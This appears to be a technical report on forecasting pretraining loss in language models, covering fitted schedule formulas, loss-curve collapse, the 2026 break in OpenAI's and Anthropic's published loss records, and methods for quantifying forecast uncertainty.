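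### Fitted formulas for learning-rate schedules

*A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) predicts the effect of a schedule by fitting a formula with seven constants to whole loss curves. The formula starts with a power law in the sum of the learning rates and subtracts a correction for each reduction in the rate. Each correction grows gradually after the reduction and then levels off.

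They fitted these constants to three runs of up to 24,000 steps and predicted the loss in runs with other schedules, some 72,000 steps long. The table gives the average absolute error of these predictions and of those from an older formula, the Momentum Law.

| Model size | Multi-Power Law | Momentum Law |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million parameters | 0.0039 | 0.0047 |
| 100 million parameters | 0.0038 | 0.0068 |
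| 400 million parameters | 0.0053 | 0.0071 |

These errors are small enough for the formula to be useful in designing learning-rate schedules. Luo and colleagues searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss, and it beat the standard cosine schedule in a real training run. But the formula doesn't include model size, so forecasters have to refit it for each model, whereas the noise model used one constant for a whole ladder of models.

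Luo and colleagues also tried a simpler correction, proportional to the total fall in the learning rate. It predicted an immediate drop in loss after a sudden cut, while the real loss fell more smoothly. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the correction did poorly because it treated the gradient noise as constant. Their own formula assumes that the learning rate changes slowly, so it should also predict too abrupt a drop after a sudden cut.

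The functional scaling law, another formula from 2025, handles this by letting the effect of old noise fade gradually. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted it to four runs of a 124-million-parameter language model. Its typical error was 0.024 on four other runs, whose schedules were not used in the fit. The error fell to 0.013 when they replaced the learning rate with the effective learning rate (the learning rate divided by the overall size of the weights). Changing only the random seed altered the loss by 0.011 to 0.016 on average, so there was little room for further improvement.

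Replacing the ordinary learning rate with the effective one mattered far more for two runs with Hyperball, a method that holds each weight matrix at a fixed size. It reduced the error from 0.251 to 0.021, even though the fit included no Hyperball runs. An update of a given length changes the direction of large weights less than that of small ones, so the sum of the learning rates can be a poor measure of progress when weight sizes differ between runs. However, the researchers took the effective rates from the finished runs, and a real forecast would have to predict them.

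Batch size is also fixed in the collapse. Li and Maddison include it by adding a noise term, inversely proportional to batch size, to a simplified model of gradient descent. Their formula has seven fitted constants, plus one for the initial size of the weights. It can predict how the loss changes with batch size for a fixed model and number of tokens, which the standard loss formula can't do.

*From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) adds that changing the batch size during a run, like changing the learning rate, can alter the scaling exponent.

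### Forecasts for larger models

*Abra* (2026) reports that the collapse also occurs outside language models, in six diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The differences between their normalized curves fell to the level of the variation between random seeds within the first 15% of training.

Bu and colleagues predicted absolute loss by combining the collapse, which gives the shape of the curve, with a fitted power law for the final loss, which gives its height. They changed the earlier method by leaving out the first few hundred steps and fitting the constant subtracted from the loss instead of using the irreducible loss. From models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters, they predicted the whole curve of a 7-billion-parameter model with an average error of 0.16%, compared with 1.06% using the normalization of Qiu and colleagues.

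Bu and colleagues' largest test was on MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active for each token. It used about 130 times the compute of the largest model in its ladder of smaller models. They used Microsoft's power law for the final loss and fitted the shape of the loss curve to the ladder's curves and the first three of the large model's 95 checkpoints. The average error on the other checkpoints was 0.34%, and the final loss was within 0.3% of the prediction. By Microsoft's power law, 0.3% of the total loss is about 2% of the reducible loss, which is equivalent to about 13% in compute.

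That is close to the accuracy of Marin's Delphi forecast, but Marin published its forecast in advance, whereas Bu and colleagues worked with a finished run. The result also depends on all runs having the same optimiser, schedule shape and number of tokens per parameter. Bu and colleagues recommend at least 2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Microsoft had also matched the amount of repeated data across its ladder. A developer who changes the data mixture partway through a large run would probably have to make the same change at the same point in every smaller run.

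The studies disagree about what to subtract from the loss before rescaling it. The algebra requires subtracting the irreducible loss, but Bergsma and colleagues got the best match by subtracting nothing. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the reducible share of the loss at 20 tokens per parameter falls from about 46% at 111 million parameters to about 20% at 3.3 billion. If nothing is subtracted, the curves for those two sizes should differ by more than 10% one eighth of the way through training. Either the standard formula describes the early part of these runs poorly, or the curves match less closely than they appear to.

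The constant that Bu and colleagues fitted has a similar problem. Unless the constant equals the irreducible loss, their formula implies that an infinitely large model would not have reached the irreducible loss halfway through an infinitely long run. The constant may work well over the tested range, but a forecaster could not use it elsewhere as a measurement of irreducible loss.

The noise model and the collapse still depend on fits for the irreducible loss, the length exponent and the power law for the final loss. If that power law fails for runs larger than those used to fit it, the whole predicted curve will be too high or too low. Knowing the curve's shape makes this error easier to catch, because a forecaster can compare a large run's early checkpoints with the prediction and revise the predicted final loss before the run has used most of its compute budget.

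## The 2026 break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The most accurate forecasts of large runs, with errors of 0.2 to 0.3%, were for runs that followed the same recipe as the smaller runs in their ladders. OpenAI and Anthropic change their recipes between models. In late 2026 both companies published records of their losses, which let outsiders see for the first time how accurate extrapolation is when the recipe changes.

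### What OpenAI published

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out set of code from its own codebase. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use loss to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He calls the measure log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy loss.

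GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 to about 2.1. These losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, which is much higher partly because ordinary text is less predictable than code.

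Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall again with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model whose loss was close to that of the much later GPT-5.5.

### A slope about seven times steeper

Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses plotted against release date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

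Someone who extended the first line from February to November 2026 would have predicted the loss to fall by less than 0.02, while the second line gives a fall of about 0.12. The forecast loss would have been too high by 0.10, or about 13% of the total loss, more than 40 times the error of the best forecasts within one recipe.

The size of the break is less certain than its existence. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a stricter test for a break, fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four capability measures and then scoring the curves on the later points. Three of the four measures had accelerated, but several curves predicted about equally well,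 so Epoch could not give a precise rate. OpenAI's record has few points after February 2026 for such a test.

The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the record may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by about 0.05 even if the model predicted the code equally well. That would hide two years of progress at the earlier rate. An uncorrected tokenizer change would make the first line too flat, but it could not produce a fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small.

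Another criticism, from the philosopher Toby Ord, is that newer models focus more on code in training and so look better on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked 19 open-weight reasoning models, using losses adjusted for tokenizer differences. Losses on code, web text and miscellaneous data were strongly correlated, and the choice of data made little difference to how loss related to capability. This supports using loss on code as a general measure. But it doesn't settle whether the break would look as large on other text, because models can rank in much the same order on code and web text even if one company's code loss falls faster than its text loss for a year.

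### Loss against compute and loss against time

A scaling law describes how loss falls with compute under a fixed recipe. OpenAI's chart plots loss against calendar time, and the company may have changed the recipe, the data and the budget between two dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

With a fixed recipe and steady growth in compute, the loss should fall more and more slowly. If compute quadruples every year and the compute exponent is 0.15, the reducible loss shrinks by 19% a year. Starting from 0.40, it falls by 0.075 in the first year and 0.061 in the second. For the loss to start falling seven times faster, therefore, either compute must grow much faster or the constants of the curve must change.

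The compute a fixed recipe would have needed depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's test code, which nobody outside the company knows. The table is based on a fall in total loss from 0.90 to 0.78, roughly the drop along METR's second line over the nine months, and again on an assumed exponent of 0.15.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Reduction in reducible loss | Increase in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
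| 0 | 13% | 2.6 times |
| 0.3 | 20% | 4.4 times |
| 0.5 | 30% | 11 times |
| 0.6 | 40% | 30 times |

A developer with new data centres could plausibly use four times the compute after nine months, but thirty times would be hard to believe. So the break could be an ordinary increase in budget or clear evidence of a better recipe, depending on a constant that is missing from the record. The exponent of 0.15 comes from Chinchilla's general text and may be wrong for code.

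Better recipes can save a lot of compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of public model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ operations. At the largest budget, better data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and better models helped as much as using 3.7 times. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks because they thought loss on a fixed dataset was not a fair measure for models trained on different data. If OpenAI's training data changed, its loss record has the same weakness.

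A better recipe could lower the coefficient or raise the exponent. If the irreducible loss is 0.5, a 30% lower coefficient would explain the whole fall at an unchanged budget. A slightly larger exponent could do the same. If two recipes with exponents of 0.15 and 0.17 perform equally at 10¹⁸ operations, the second recipe's reducible loss is 30% lower at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Some improvements seem to grow with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which the mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If the saving grows as a power of compute, this is equivalent to raising the scaling law's exponent by about 11%, for example from 0.15 to 0.167. A developer who tested such a change only on small runs would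 see little reason to adopt it.

### A backlog or a lasting acceleration

In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the break can be explained with mostly public information. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research continued and its compute grew. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After Spud, the company could use its spare compute in a series of larger runs. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left enough time for such runs.

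gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat", and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out. The arithmetic gives it some support. From GPT-3.5 to late 2026 the loss fell by 0.05 to 0.06 a year on average. That is close to the 0.06 to 0.075 in the example above, where compute quadrupled every year and the recipe stayed the same. On those assumptions, the slow years before 2026 need more explaining than the fast months that followed.

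Alternatively, research itself may have sped up, perhaps because AI now does part of it. Pachocki's post suggests that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027. AI's largest effect would then come after the break, although AI may have helped with the 2026 models too.

In 2027, the loss should fall more slowly again if OpenAI has used up its backlog, whereas faster research would keep it falling quickly. Falling from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of OpenAI's 0.68 to 0.70 window, would take about five months at the new rate and about three years at the old one.

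METR has also had to explain why two broad measures of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many benchmarks) and METR's own index, show no break at the same time. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use a long output, such as a chain of reasoning, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes.

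*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. But to explain why total capability shows no break, gains from longer outputs would have to have slowed just as the loss began to fall faster, unless the capability indexes respond only weakly to loss. METR offers the idea only as a possible explanation.

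### Anthropic's record

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, with comments by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the first author on the 2020 scaling study. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss.

OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different datasets, so their values are not comparable. Even the slopes are hard to compare, because the same improvement can change the loss by different amounts on different text. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have started falling faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR attributes part of this difference to OpenAI's loss having been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

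This fits the backlog account, since a company that never stopped improving its pretraining would have less to catch up on. Companies' capability scores have also broken from trend at different times. In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suggests that both companies gained from the same method, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. A break in one company's record is therefore weak evidence that the whole field has sped up.

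Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised Anthropic's capability scores but left the loss almost unchanged. Ivanov measured this effect in open models and found that, at a fixed loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open models improved overall. Even a perfect forecast of loss would therefore miss a large part of what makes newer models more capable.

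Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many far fewer. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" allows the strongest models to have used more. McCandlish gave only an upper limit and didn't name the models it covers, so loss can't be plotted against compute from his statement.

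### What a fit or a theory could have predicted

The break is consistent with the standard loss formula, which doesn't include time as a variable. OpenAI may well have forecast each new model accurately from a ladder of smaller models trained with the new recipe. An outsider with the old recipe's curve could have forecast only what that recipe would achieve with more compute. Extending the straight line through the years before 2026, by contrast, meant assuming that recipes and budgets would keep changing at the same pace.

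None of the current theories could have predicted the break either, but some imply limits on what a new recipe can change. If Liu and Gore are right that generic mechanisms fix the exponents, a better recipe should lower only the coefficients. The reducible losses of the old and new recipes would form parallel lines on logarithmic axes, and the percentage of compute saved in small runs would also be saved at the frontier. If many improvements instead grow with scale, as in Davidson's example, the lines would spread apart and small runs would understate the gain.

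Theories based on the data allow the exponent to change with the training mix, and some models of gradient descent allow it to change with the optimiser. Forecasting across recipes with any of these theories requires knowing how much a particular filter, architecture or optimiser changes each constant. For most changes, developers still have to measure this by training models.

### Data that would separate the explanations

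The most useful evidence would be two ladders, one for the old recipe and one for the new, trained on the same range of budgets and tested on the same text. The three simplest explanations predict different results:

| Measurement | Steeper exponent | Lower coefficient | Larger budget only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage gap in reducible loss between the recipes at equal compute | Grows with scale | Same at every scale | None |
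| Compute the old recipe needs to match the new one | A growing multiple | A constant multiple | The same amount |
| Position of the 2026 models on the old recipe's curve | Increasingly far below it | Below it by a constant percentage | On it |

The answer is probably a mixture, so the ladders would need to reach large compute budgets. With exponents of 0.15 and 0.17, the gap between the recipes changes by less than 5% for each tenfold increase in compute. An error in the irreducible loss could hide a change that small, so the fits to both ladders should use the same value for the irreducible loss.

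For the frontier models, OpenAI would need to publish the training compute, model size and number of training tokens behind each point, and say which models share a pretraining run. Reporting losses per character instead of per token would remove the doubt about the tokenizer. Results on several kinds of text would show how much of the fall is specific to code. Training a model with the old recipe and the compute of a 2026 model would help to isolate the effect of the compute budget. That would be expensive at full scale, but Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, so they may already have much of the data from smaller runs.

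## How much uncertainty each kind of prediction carries

A forecast of a large model's loss can be wrong for five different reasons:

- Noise between runs: two runs with the same settings but different random seeds end at slightly different losses.
- Estimation: a ladder has a limited number of noisy runs, which leaves the formula's constants uncertain.
- Choice of formula: another formula may fit the ladder equally well and extrapolate differently.
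- Regime: the target may lie outside the conditions in which the theory or the power law holds.
- Change of recipe: the developer may train the target with different data, architecture or optimiser settings.

Most published intervals cover only noise and estimation.

| Approach | What it predicts | What the forecaster must fit or measure | Largest test on language | What the stated interval covers |
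|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted five-constant curve | Final loss for any model size and amount of data | All five constants | 10²³ operations, forecast in advance | Noise and estimation |
| Dimension of the data | A minimum for the model-size exponent | The dimension; all coefficients and the irreducible loss | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | No interval, only a limit |
| Frequency of facts or skills | Data and model-size exponents | The tail index; all coefficients and the irreducible loss | Six Pythia models | Estimation of the tail index |
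| Text statistics | Data exponent | Two statistics of the text; everything else in the formula | 600 million parameters | Estimation of the two statistics |
| Softmax, width and depth | All the exponents | All coefficients and the irreducible loss | Pythia, 12 billion parameters | Noise and estimation, if the exponents are right |
| Random-feature model | Exponents for time, size, data and compute | Two constants that nobody has measured for a language model | None that uses measured constants | No interval for language |
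| Collapse of loss curves | Shape of the loss curve during a run | A power law for the final loss and the constant to subtract | 2.8 trillion parameters, after the run had finished | Noise, for the shape only |

No approach in the table has an interval that accounts for its assumptions being wrong or for a new recipe. The intervals also describe different quantities, so a narrow interval for an exponent doesn't imply a narrow one for the loss.

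### How much data halves the loss

Errors in exponents are easier to compare as amounts of data. According to the formula Zhao and Ren give, halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, where α is the data exponent.

| Origin of the exponent | Data exponent | Data needed to halve the reducible loss | Range at one standard error | Range at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of TinyStories | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 42 times | 33 to 56 times | 27 to 77 times |
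| Statistics of WikiText | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 136 times | 65 to 393 times | 38 to 1,900 times |
| Softmax theory | 1/3 | 8 times | – | – |

The ranges are lopsided because the multiplier depends exponentially on 1/α. For WikiText, an 18% error in the exponent makes the upper end of the one-standard-error range six times the lower end.

The softmax theory's prediction has no range because its exponent is derived, not measured. The exponents that Liu and Gore fitted to individual Pythia models, 0.31 to 0.37, correspond to multipliers of 6.5 to 9.4.

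One third is more than 11 standard errors above the TinyStories exponent and almost 8 above the WikiText one. Errors in measuring the text can't plausibly explain gaps that large. Either one of the theories is wrong, or they describe different things, since Cagnetta and colleagues tested the total loss on repeated data and Liu and Gore describe the reducible loss in a single pass. The stated errors don't account for either possibility, so a forecaster who used either interval alone would be far too confident.

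With 42 times the data, the data penalty would fall to 50% of its starting value under the TinyStories exponent, 59% under the WikiText exponent and 29% under an exponent of one third. These percentages are relative, so the forecaster still needs a fit to predict an absolute loss.

### Bootstrapping a forecast

The usual way to get an interval for a fitted curve's prediction is to bootstrap the fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* refitted the formula to 4,000 resamples of its runs, and each refit gives values for all five constants. A forecaster can predict the loss with each set of values and use the range of, say, the middle 90% of predictions as the interval.

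Each set of fitted parameters should be kept together because errors in the coefficient and exponent can offset each other. The replication's data coefficient was 2,085, with a large standard error of 1,293. At 100 billion tokens, raising that coefficient by one standard error would increase the data penalty by 62%, and raising the data exponent by one standard error would cut it by 40%. Raising both would change the penalty by only about 2%. Treating the two errors as independent would make the forecast seem much less certain than it is.

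Even a precise fit becomes less certain with distance. If the irreducible loss is known, the standard error of the predicted reducible loss, as a fraction of that loss, is roughly

√(s₀² + s_α² × [ln(C/C₀)]²)

C₀ is the midpoint of the ladder's compute range on a logarithmic scale, s₀ is the fractional error at C₀, and s_α is the error in the exponent. An exponent error of 0.01 contributes an error of about 7% at 1,000 times C₀, however accurate the fit is at C₀. Zhao and Ren draw a widening band of this kind for artificial data and note that it holds only if the power law and the assumed irreducible loss are correct.

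A bootstrap can also make an interval too narrow. For Farseer, Liu and Gore kept 926 of their 1,000 refits and discarded the rest because they failed to converge to usable constants. If the discarded samples were the unusual ones, the remaining refits understate the uncertainty. With few measurements, the error estimate also depends on the method. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated how fast correlations decay in WikiText from only six distances. Their regression gave a standard error of 0.13 and a bootstrap gave 0.16, and they reported the larger value.

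Most ladders have one run at each setting, so a bootstrap can't distinguish a lucky seed from a formula that fits badly at that point. In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) dealt with this by fine-tuning each model five times on each of nine language tasks. They had pretrained the models, small text-classification networks with 10,000 to 85 million parameters. They then used a hierarchical bootstrap, which accounts for the grouping of runs by model size, to calculate intervals for both the slope and the predicted scores.

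On the four tasks where a straight line on logarithmic axes explained more than 95% of the variation among the smaller models, the predicted score for the largest model was within 3% of the actual score. On the other five tasks, the error reached 17.5%, though it was below 1% on one. A poor fit is therefore a useful but imperfect sign that the prediction may be inaccurate.

The interval for the curve also leaves out the noise in the target run. In the small language models that Liu, Zheng and colleagues studied, changing the seed changed the loss by more than 0.01 on average. An error of 0.2% on a loss of 2 is only 0.004. At that level of accuracy, a forecaster needs to know how much the loss varies between seeds at the target's size, but developers can rarely afford to repeat a very large run to find out.

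### Errors that resampling cannot reveal

Resampling a ladder doesn't test the assumptions behind a theory. For example, the theory based on the dimension of the data gets its model-size exponent of 4/d by assuming that the function the network has to learn is smooth enough to have bounded curvature. Zhao and Ren derive a more general result for squared error, in which the exponent is at least 2γs/d, where s measures the smoothness of the function and γ measures how well the network reuses its parameters. Setting s to 2 and γ to 1 gives 4/d. Setting s to 1 instead halves the guaranteed exponent, and measuring the dimension wouldn't show which value of s is right.

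A seemingly minor change in the training recipe can alter the fitted exponent. Ivgi and colleagues repeated their fits using fine-tuning settings chosen for a large model instead of tuning them at every size. On a question-answering task, the exponent rose from 0.22 ± 0.01 to 0.30 ± 0.07. The small models did unusually badly without tuning, which made the improvement with size look steeper than it was. Halving the error would take 23 times the parameters with the tuned exponent and 10 times with the untuned one.

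Bootstrapping OpenAI's earlier losses could not have shown that the 2026 break was coming, because all of those losses came from before the change. Records of how far past forecasts missed when developers changed their recipes would be a better guide, but they are mostly private.

### Bayesian extrapolation

A Bayesian forecast begins with a prior, a judgement about which curves are plausible before seeing the losses from the smaller training runs. Those losses then make some curves more likely than others, and the forecast is the range of predictions from all the curves, weighted by how likely each curve is. The range can include uncertainty about the formula as well as its constants, since the prior can contain several formulas.

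In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 1.6 million artificial curves from their prior, hid the later part of each one, and trained a transformer to predict it from the earlier part. The transformer outputs a probability for each of 1,000 ranges of values. It forecasts a new curve in a single pass, without refitting.

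The prior includes curves that fall smoothly, curves that fall with one to three changes of slope, and curves that fall, rise and fall again (double descent). The researchers tested the network on 324 real curves and compared it with ordinary and Bayesian fits of five formulas and with an older network for extrapolating training curves.

In the table, the typical error is roughly a percentage of the true value. The calibration gap is the typical difference between an interval's stated probability and the share of results that fall inside it. It is the square root of the published calibration error.

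| Curves | Number | Typical error, new network | Typical error, best alternative | Calibration gap, new network | Calibration gap, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 72 | 2.8% | 4.1% | 23 points | 20 points |
| Language tasks and small language models | 44 | 1.9% | 2.2% | 34 points | 35 points |
| Larger collection of language models | 192 | 2.7% | 2.9% | 25 points | 32 points |
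| Double descent | 16 | 3.4% | 4.7% | 29 points | 39 points |

The network had the lowest typical error in all four groups and the best calibration in three, but its calibration gaps are still large. With a gap of 25 points, an interval labelled 90% might contain the result only 65% of the time, or one labelled 50% might contain it 75% of the time. The published score doesn't show whether the intervals tend to be too narrow or too wide.

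The prior also excludes later changes of slope from training examples whose visible part is falling, even though this is the failure forecasters have most reason to fear. Lee and colleagues excluded them because almost anything could happen after an unforeseen break, so allowing for one would have made the predictions very uncertain. Most language-model ladders end while the loss is still falling, so the network's intervals do not account for a change in the trend.

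Broadening the prior to include curves that rise made the network much better on double descent, but increased its typical error on the language group from 1.5% to 1.9%. The researchers also adjusted the prior by hand until its curves looked like real ones from several fields, which may have made the tests somewhat easier. Each curve depends on only one quantity, such as the amount of data, while a forecast for a language model usually has to account for both data and model size.

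### Choosing the runs that reduce uncertainty most

A forecaster can also narrow an interval by choosing better runs for the ladder. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, developed a method that picks one run at a time:

1. Fit the formula to the finished runs from many starting points, and keep several different fits that explain them well.
2. Estimate the uncertainty of the forecast at the target scale. This is the uncertainty within each fit plus the disagreement between the fits.
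3. For every run on a list of candidates, calculate how much its result would be expected to reduce that uncertainty. Divide by the run's cost raised to the power 0.4, which favours cheap runs without always choosing them.
4. Train the model with the best score, add its result and repeat.

The method was tested on eight prediction problems with 65 formulas. The accuracy measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average of the target losses. On Farseer, the method used 10% of the ladder's total training compute and reached an R² of 0.93 on the held-out large runs. Choosing runs at random reached 0.79 with the same compute, and always choosing the run that needed the least compute reached 0.68. Fitting all 404 runs gave 0.91.

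Across the eight problems, the chosen runs gave an average R² of 0.79, compared with 0.71 for all the runs, although on two problems the method used half of the total compute instead of a tenth. Li and colleagues attribute the better result from fewer runs to a mismatch between the formula and the data. If low-compute runs follow a slightly different trend from high-compute ones, fitting the low-compute runs closely can make the extrapolation worse. Using only the lower-compute half of the runs gave an average R² of 0.32, and using only the higher-compute half gave 0.61.

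The method still relies on the formula, and Li and colleagues warn that it may fail when the loss changes abruptly beyond the ladder in a way the formula can't represent. On the hardest problem, predicting loss from the learning rate, batch size, model size and data together, the method reached only 0.22, and using all the data reached only 0.04. They measured how accurate the central forecasts were, but not how often the calculated uncertainty range contained the true loss.

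The same calculation could help settle a dispute between theories. A researcher could keep one fit for each theory, instead of several fits of one formula, and choose the runs within budget on which the theories' predictions differ most.

### Using a theory to constrain a fit

Fixing the exponents at their theoretical values, as Liu and Gore do, has a large effect on the estimated irreducible loss:

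| Fit to Chinchilla's runs | Constants fitted | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents free (240 runs) | 5 | 1.817 ± 0.03 |
| Exponents fixed, separate terms for width and depth (235 runs) | 4 | 1.785 ± 0.006 |
| Exponents fixed, one term for model size (235 runs) | 3 | 1.762 ± 0.003 |

The fits use different fitting losses and ways of estimating error, which may account for part of the change. But removing the trade-off between the exponents and the irreducible loss should account for most of the narrowing. For the same reason, fixing the exponents should narrow the prediction envelopes that Mlodozeniec and Frei found.

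However, the narrower intervals are misleading because they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of formula. The two fits with fixed exponents use the same runs and theory but different versions of the formula, and their estimates of the irreducible loss differ by 0.023, almost four times the larger of their two errors.

If the theory is slightly wrong, its prediction error grows with scale. With the exponents fixed, Farseer's model-size coefficient has an error of only 1%. But if the correct exponent is the freely fitted 0.30 rather than one third, and the two curves agree in the middle of the ladder, the true size penalty at 1,000 times that model size would be 26% higher than the constrained fit predicts.

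Other things being equal, fixing an exponent at the value a theory predicts improves the forecast when the theory's error is smaller than the error of the fitted exponent. The Chinchilla replication estimated the data exponent with a standard error of 0.02, so fixing it at one third should help if the true value lies between about 0.31 and 0.35.

A less drastic method is to treat the theory as a prior with its own error. If the fit gives an exponent α_f with error s_f, and the theory gives α_t with error s_t, the combined estimate is

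α = (α_f/s_f² + α_t/s_t²) / (1/s_f² + 1/s_t²)

and its error is 1/√(1/s_f² + 1/s_t²). The replication's exponent was 0.366 ± 0.02. Combining it with one third, and allowing the theory an error of 0.02, gives 0.350 ± 0.014. The choice of 0.02 is a judgement about how far to trust the theory, which at least puts that judgement where others can see it.

The formula gives a precise answer even when its inputs are inconsistent. Combining the same fitted exponent with the TinyStories value of 0.185 ± 0.013 gives 0.239 ± 0.011, an interval narrower than either original and far from both. There is no reason to expect the exponents to match, because the two texts are different, but the result would not alert a forecaster who used the TinyStories value to the mismatch. A simple check is to compare the gap between theory and fit with their combined error. Here the gap is more than seven times that error,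 so the forecaster should find out what is wrong before combining the values. For a theoretical value of one third, with the same allowance for the theory's error, the gap is only slightly larger than the combined error.

### A fair test

A test comparing mechanistic models with fitted power laws should score their prediction intervals as well as their central forecasts. It should measure both coverage, the share of results that fall inside the intervals, and sharpness, how narrow the intervals are. Coverage should be close to 90% for 90% intervals. Both measures are needed because very wide intervals easily achieve high coverage, while scoring only sharpness rewards overconfidence.

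The interval score for a 90% interval is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower is better. Suppose one forecaster predicts a loss of 1.80 to 1.84, another predicts 1.76 to 1.90, and the actual loss is 1.85. The narrow interval scores 0.04 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.24. The wide interval scores better, at 0.14, because it contains the result and so its score is just its width.

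The test would need five parts, and researchers have already done some version of each:

1. Forecasters publish their predictions and intervals before the large run finishes. Marin has done this with fitted curves for its central forecasts. Cagnetta and colleagues published their exponents together with the experiments that tested them, and Liu and Gore used runs that other people had already finished.
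2. Every input comes from small runs or from the text itself. Token correlations meet this condition, because they require only counting. The other statistic in Cagnetta and colleagues' theory does not yet, since they measured it on the models trained with the most data. Bu and colleagues' forecast for Microsoft's model used its first three checkpoints.
3. A fitted curve gets the same compute budget as the theory, including whatever the theory spends on measuring its inputs. Li and Maddison came close by fitting their formula and the standard one to the same small runs. To make the comparison as hard as possible for the theory, the fitted rival should also choose its runs well, for example with Li and colleagues' method.
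4. The test covers several ladders with different texts, architectures and optimisers, and at least one in which the recipe changes. Liu and Gore used three model families, and Mlodozeniec and Frei used four ladders, but all of those runs were finished.
5. The organisers score coverage and sharpness at several distances, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 times the ladder's largest compute. Lee and colleagues measured calibration on finished curves, and also used a score that rewards both accuracy and well-judged uncertainty.

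Coverage is hard to measure with only a few ladders. A forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the result only 70% of the time would have a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. With 30 independent forecasts, the chance of getting at least 27 right falls below 1%. Checkpoints from a single run aren't independent, because an error in the predicted final loss affects all of them.

Thirty runs at the frontier would be far too expensive, but most of the test could use smaller targets. A ladder that stops at 10¹⁸ operations, with a target at 10²¹, would test a 1,000-fold extrapolation for about 1% of the compute of Delphi's largest run. Thirty such targets would use about a third of that run's compute, plus the compute for the ladders. They could show whether a theory's intervals deserve any trust before someone uses them at the frontier, though not whether the theory holds there.
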